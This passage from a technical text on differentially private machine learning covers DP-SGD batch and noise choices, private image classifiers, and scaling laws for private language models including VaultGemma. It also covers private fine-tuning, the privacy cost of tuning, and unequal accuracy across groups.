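Since s² is proportional to T, this bound depends on η and T only through their product. At the best value of ηT, it is 4L√(F₀Md/ρ)/n. For the earlier example with F₀ = M = 1, the bound is 0.018, which corresponds to a gradient length of 0.13. About 224 rounds are enough to reach this value, and more rounds do not improve it.

For non-convex generalised linear models, Song and colleagues replace d with r, the dimension of the records' span. They state a bound of order L√r/(εn) on the gradient's norm, but the calculation above gives a bound of that order only on the squared norm.

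For unseen data and smooth losses, *Differentially Private Stochastic Optimization* (2021) gives a rate of

1/n^(1/3) + d^(1/5)/(εn)^(2/5).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.10 at n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and ε = 1. For losses that have corners but become convex after adding a multiple of ‖w‖², the two terms in the paper's rate are 0.10 and 0.15.

These results describe averages over many possible runs. Mukherjee and Liu (2025), in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods*, prove that with probability one, the smallest gradient so far in a run of DP-SGD shrinks to zero. They assume that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the directions of per-record gradients are not very skewed. The result also covers two common forms of momentum. However, their privacy guarantee is for one update at a time, and they keep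 the noise per round fixed, so the total privacy loss under composition grows without limit. The theorem therefore does not show that the gradient approaches zero under a fixed privacy budget.

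## Choosing steps, batch size and noise when training neural networks

The bounds for non-convex losses are too loose to configure a real training run, so developers choose the number of steps, the batch size and the noise by experiment, using a privacy accountant to hold ε fixed. With batches of B records, the noise in the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call σ/B the noise-batch ratio. It predicts accuracy better than σ alone, because a large σ adds little noise to the averaged gradient when the batch is also large.

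### Where larger batches stop helping

Suppose a million people contribute one record each, and a run of 1,000 steps must have μ = 1, which gives ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For each of three batch sizes, the table gives σ from the approximation for random batches, followed by the σ that the run needs according to closer estimates of the privacy loss.

| Batch size | σ from the approximation | σ/B | True ε at that σ | σ needed for ε = 4.38 | Corrected σ/B |
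|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 to 10.4 | about 0.46 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50,000 | 1.72 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | about 4.5 | about 1.77 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 31.6 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.38 | 31.6 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The approximation is nearly right for batches of 50,000 but fails for batches of 1,000, where each person takes part only about once. In the row for batches of 1,000, the lower bound on ε comes from an attacker who looks only at the largest noisy sum, and the upper bound comes from Rényi accounting.

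Increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 50,000 records cuts the noise in each average by a factor of 13. Even a small batch needs a σ of almost one half, because less noise would expose a person in the one step that uses their record. As the batch grows, σ can at first grow more slowly than the batch size, so the noise in the average falls. Once σ is well above 1, it must rise in proportion to the batch size, and the ratio of σ to batch size settles at √T/(nμ), the value for full-data training. Using all million records instead of 50,000 takes 20 times the computation and lowers the noise by only about a tenth.

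McKenna and colleagues cite a rule that puts the turning point near a batch size of n√(ε/T), which is 66,000 here. Above that size, reducing the noise much further requires more people, a weaker privacy guarantee or fewer steps. Cutting the number of steps to a quarter would halve the noise floor, but the model would also get less training.

Two runs with the same ε and δ can still protect people differently. With batches of 50,000, the best attacker's detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by about 37 percentage points. With batches of 1,000 and σ = 0.46, this gap is at most 14 points, because the leakage is concentrated in rare cases that expose a record almost completely. McKenna and colleagues found large differences in this gap at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸ when they varied only the batch size and the noise matched to it. They recommend reporting the gap, called the attacker's advantage,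 alongside ε.

### Image classifiers trained from scratch

For years, many researchers thought that DP-SGD could not train large networks, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that much of the accuracy loss came from poor training settings. They started with a 40-layer network that reached 50.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and made five changes in turn:

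| Change | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Normalise activations within each image | 66.3% |
| Raise the batch size to 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Standardise the network's weights | 71.2% |
| Use 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Average the parameters over recent steps | 79.7% |

Some of these changes adapt ordinary methods to the privacy analysis. Batch normalisation, the usual way to stabilise deep networks, mixes information from different images, so one person could affect everyone's gradient. Normalising within each image avoids this. For the altered copies, De and colleagues averaged each image's 16 gradients before clipping, so the image still contributed one vector of length at most C. Averaging the parameters is post-processing, so it does not add to the privacy loss.

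The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without public training data. The first and last rows come from *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026), and the last row is that paper's own method, TP-TopK. The runs differ in network and privacy accountant, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD as introduced by Abadi and colleagues | 55.2% | 60.8% | 68.5% |
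| De and colleagues, 40-layer network | 56.4% | 70.7% | 81.4% |
| TP-TopK | 64.4% | 71.1% | 72.8% |

The best accuracy at ε = 8 has hardly changed since 2022. Shortly after De and colleagues published, another group combined their techniques with a different normalisation layer and reached 82.5%. The same kind of network exceeds 95% without privacy. Accuracy has improved more at ε = 1, where one method reached 72.3% after pretraining on images generated by random processes, which contain no personal data.

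Some higher figures come with a weaker privacy guarantee. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4, but they protect only the images and treat the labels as public. This may be suitable for X-rays whose diagnoses are already in a public registry, but not for datasets whose diagnoses must be kept secret.

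On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, private training from scratch is still far less accurate than non-private training. De and colleagues raised the best private accuracy from 6.9% at ε = 13.2 to 32.4% at ε = 8, and later work reached 39.2%.

Claims of progress also need care because the results of private training vary so much from run to run. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, reran 11 methods that their inventors had presented as the best available. They reproduced all the original results, but only seven methods kept their full gains on other datasets or networks. The claims for some of the other four rested on a single run, which may have been lucky.

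Larger batches do not always help. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 on two medical datasets while keeping the number of passes fixed. This improved results in 80% of the experiments on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. It did not help on EyePACS, which has only 35,126 training photographs of retinas. With the larger batch, 20 passes over so few images take only about 170 steps, compared with almost 700 before, and the models probably did not finish learning. With more passes, larger batches helped one of the models.

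### Scaling laws for private language models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training, so a developer can use small runs to plan a large one. Without privacy, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. McKenna and colleagues looked for an equivalent rule when ε and the number of people are also fixed.

In the experiments, BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters learned to fill in missing words. The training text had about 3.3 billion words, cut into sequences of 512 tokens. Runs lasted 128,000 steps and used a private version of the Adam optimiser. The experiments covered 18 noise-batch ratios from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶, runs without noise, and three learning rates.

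All these runs used batches of only 1,024 sequences. McKenna and colleagues assumed that the loss depends on σ and B almost entirely through their ratio, so a small batch can stand in for a larger one whose σ is larger by the same factor. To evaluate a planned run, they used an accountant to find the ratio it would need, then looked up the loss for that ratio, model size and number of steps. They could therefore use one set of experiments to estimate the loss for many values of ε and many dataset sizes.

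To fill the gaps between experiments, they smoothed the measured losses and interpolated. For longer runs, they fitted a curve of the form E + A/T^a to each model size and noise level. They also fitted a single formula to all the data:

loss ≈ E + A₁/d^0.47 + A₂/N^0.12 + A₃ · d^0.07 · s^0.95,

where d is the number of parameters, N is the number of training examples, and E and the A's are constants. The quantity s measures the effect of noise on a scale from 0 to 1:

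s = 1/(1 + e^(−(ln(σ/B) + 8)/1.6)).

It equals one half at a ratio of about 0.0003. In the example with a million people, increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 50,000 lowers s from 0.55 to 0.20, but going from 50,000 to the full dataset barely changes it. The factor d^0.07 means that the same noise harms a model with ten times as many parameters about 17% more. McKenna and colleagues used interpolation for their main results because they had chosen the S-shaped curve only for its fit.

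Their main finding is that private training needs much smaller models and much more data per parameter. The table lists the best configurations at the point where more computation stops helping, with δ = 10⁻⁸ and one sequence per person.

| People | ε | Parameters | Steps | Batch size | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 4.6 million | 2,500 | 8,200 | 2,300 | 5.89 |
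| 1 million | 4 | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 | 4,100 | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 1 | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 23,000 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 26,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 1 | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 | 49,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 67,000 | 1.66 |

Most of the extra computation should go into larger batches. As the dataset grows from 1 million to 100 million people at ε = 4, the best batch size grows by a factor of 38, the model size by 17 and the number of steps by less than 8. The turning-point rule n√(ε/T) predicts these batch sizes well, giving 25,000, 191,000 and 904,000 at ε = 4.

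Adding more people to the dataset can also lower the loss as much as weakening the privacy guarantee. Training on 10 million people at ε = 64 gives a loss of 1.66, the same as training on 100 million at ε = 4. At the other dataset sizes listed, having ten times as many people also offsets a sixteenfold reduction in ε almost exactly.

Near the optimum, many combinations of model size, batch size and steps have almost the same loss, but a poor combination needs far more computation to reach it. For 10 million people and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, McKenna and colleagues compared the best private configuration with three fixed ones. One of the three, a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, was close to what the non-private rule recommends and performed very badly at most values of ε. The best private configuration matched the strongest of the three with a fifth of the computation,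 and matched the 335-million-parameter model with less than a hundredth.

Two assumptions limit how far one can trust these numbers. The first is that smaller batches have no advantage at the same ratio, as the theory predicts. In a test at a ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, however, batches of 128 reached a loss of 3.59 and batches of 8,192 a loss of 4.06. McKenna and colleagues ruled out several explanations but did not find the cause. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results, so the assumption may be safer for the large batches that matter in practice. The second assumption is that reused data works as well as fresh data. The last row of the table uses each person's data about 430 times, but the experiments made less than one pass over their text. The predictions therefore fit best when each person can supply fresh text throughout training.

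### VaultGemma

Google used an extended version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained privately from scratch and released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, gives the settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Privacy guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protected unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English |
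| Steps | 100,000 |
| Average batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips |

The noise-batch ratio is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so even with a billion parameters, the noise vector in one step is about 4% as long as the clipping bound. The run processed 53 trillion tokens, about four passes over the data, and its final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

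Each sequence has only about a 0.00004 chance of joining a given batch. At that low a probability, the approximation for random batches would put ε near 0.3 instead of 2. Google used a numerical accountant with Poisson sampling and a maximum batch size.

The guarantee covers one sequence at a time, rather than a whole document or all of a person's data. The program packs short documents together and splits long ones, so a long text can fill several sequences. It can also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. For seven identical sequences, the general rule for group privacy gives only ε = 14 with a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. These figures give no meaningful guarantee to someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, was not private either.

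The next table compares accuracy on standard tests with two models trained without privacy. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
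| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The scores broadly support this, although GPT-2 is clearly ahead on two of the six tests. The private model trails Gemma 3 most in general knowledge. This is expected because a rare fact may appear in only a few sequences, and the guarantee limits what the model can learn from any one sequence.

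Google also tested whether VaultGemma reproduces its training text. It gave the model the first 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original text. VaultGemma produced no detectable copies, either exact or with up to 10% of the text changed, while every earlier Gemma model produced some. The test cannot rule out other attacks, but the formal privacy guarantee for each sequence does not depend on the test.

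No open model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been trained privately from scratch since its release. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first such model with a billion parameters, and a list of Google Research posts through July 2026 includes no successor.

### Fine-tuning a public model privately

Most developers avoid this loss of accuracy by first training a model on public data without noise, then using DP-SGD only to adapt it to private data. The table shows De and colleagues' results with and without such pretraining.

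| Private dataset | ε | From scratch | After public pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 32.4% | 86.7% |

Fine-tuning the same pretrained network on ImageNet without privacy reached 88.5% accuracy, so privacy lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. At ε = 0.5, the private accuracy was still 83.8%.

The theory for convex losses suggests why pretraining on public data helps. Its error bound is proportional to the distance between the starting point and the best parameters, and pretraining shortens that distance. Training then needs fewer steps, so each step needs less noise. A developer can also train only the last layer, so the noise affects thousands of parameters instead of millions. The network has already learned to recognise edges, shapes and grammar from the public data, so it doesn't need to use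 privacy budget to learn them.

These benchmarks probably make the method look better than it is, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of everyday photographs. Mokhtari and colleagues note that one large public model classifies CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without seeing any of its training images, which corresponds to ε = 0. The same model does no better than chance on EyePACS. They measure performance on EyePACS by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. At ε = 8, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 80.8% on EyePACS, compared with 57.7% for the same type of network trained from scratch and 67.4% for the best method without public data. On CheXpert, at ε = 1, pretraining on ImageNet gave almost no advantage over hand-designed image features.

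In a 2022 position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned whether data scraped from the web should count as public for this purpose, since people may have posted it for a narrow audience, or others may have posted it without their consent. Private fine-tuning does not remove anything the model memorised earlier, and the VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

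The guarantee from private fine-tuning holds for the private records whatever the model learned before, and a hospital protecting its patients gains a great deal of accuracy by starting from a public model. But the guarantee doesn't cover the people in the pretraining data. A developer can protect them only by choosing that data more carefully or by pretraining privately too. Google recommends VaultGemma as a base for the second approach, with the loss of accuracy shown above. A claim that a model is private should state which data the guarantee covers.

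### Setting the clipping bound and learning rate

The clipping bound C and the learning rate η interact. If C is smaller than the length of every gradient, clipping rescales all of them to length C. Halving C then halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, and doubling η restores the same updates. De and colleagues divide the noisy gradient by C so that changing C no longer changes the size of the steps. They then fix C at 1 and tune only η and σ.

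De and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a wide range of small clipping bounds worked almost equally well with a suitably adjusted learning rate. So noise often seems to do more harm than clipping bias in neural networks. In the medical experiments of Mokhtari and colleagues, however, the models with the largest gradients did best at C = 10, the highest bound tested.

The best learning rate falls slowly as noise increases. McKenna and colleagues found that 2⁻⁷ worked best at every model size without noise, and they tried 2⁻⁷, 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁹ when they added noise. For VaultGemma, Google trained seven small models with different learning rates at each setting, fitted a parabola to their losses and used the rate at its lowest point. De and colleagues found that the best learning rate rises in proportion to batch size when batches are small but stays constant when they are large.

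### The privacy cost of tuning

Each trial run reads the private data, so tuning leaks information even if the developer publishes only the last model. Suppose a developer tries ten settings with μ = 1 each and uses the results to choose one. Composition gives μ = √10 ≈ 3.2 for the whole procedure, which raises ε from 4.4 to about 18. Published results usually omit the privacy loss from tuning. De and colleagues state in a footnote that their ε does not include it.

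Other ways of choosing these settings lose less privacy. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed in 2021 that if a developer draws the number of trials at random and keeps only the best result, the total privacy loss is a small multiple of the loss from one run, even with many trials. Developers can also tune on public data that resembles the private data, which causes no privacy loss but may lead to poor settings if the two datasets differ.

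Tuning also takes a lot of computation because each trial needs large batches. *TAN Without a Burn* reduces this computation by more than a factor of 100. When σ is large, the total privacy loss is close to √T/(n · σ/B), so it depends on the noise-batch ratio σ/B and the number of steps T, but not on σ and B separately. A developer can therefore shrink σ and B by the same factor, search for good settings with small batches, and then scale both back up for the final run. The trial runs save computation but not privacy budget, because their low σ gives little or no privacy.

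### Unequal losses in accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2019 that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups, and that the groups for which the model was already less accurate without DP-SGD tend to lose the most.

Clipping is one cause, because a model usually fits the majority first, which leaves the minority with larger gradients, and clipping shortens those the most. In the toy dataset of −3, −3 and 9, for example, it shortens the gradient of the record at 9 the most.

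Noise is the other cause. Suppose k people share a pattern that nobody else has. Over T full-data steps, their clipped gradients add up to a vector of length at most kCT. The total noise, with σ = √T/μ, has length about CT√d/μ. The group's total gradient is therefore shorter than the noise unless k exceeds √d/μ, which is 1,000 people for a model with a million parameters and μ = 1. More steps do not change this threshold, because both lengths are proportional to T. Collecting more data from the majority does not help the group either.

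Reducing the number of directions the model has to learn lowers the threshold, so public pretraining should narrow the gap. In 2023, Leonard Berrada and others reported that the accuracy of their privately fine-tuned image classifiers differed no more between demographic groups than that of non-private ones. That result depends on pretraining data that represents the smaller groups well. A developer can check for a gap by measuring accuracy separately for each group. If the test records are private, publishing those figures also uses privacy budget, and the figures are noisiest for the smallest groups.
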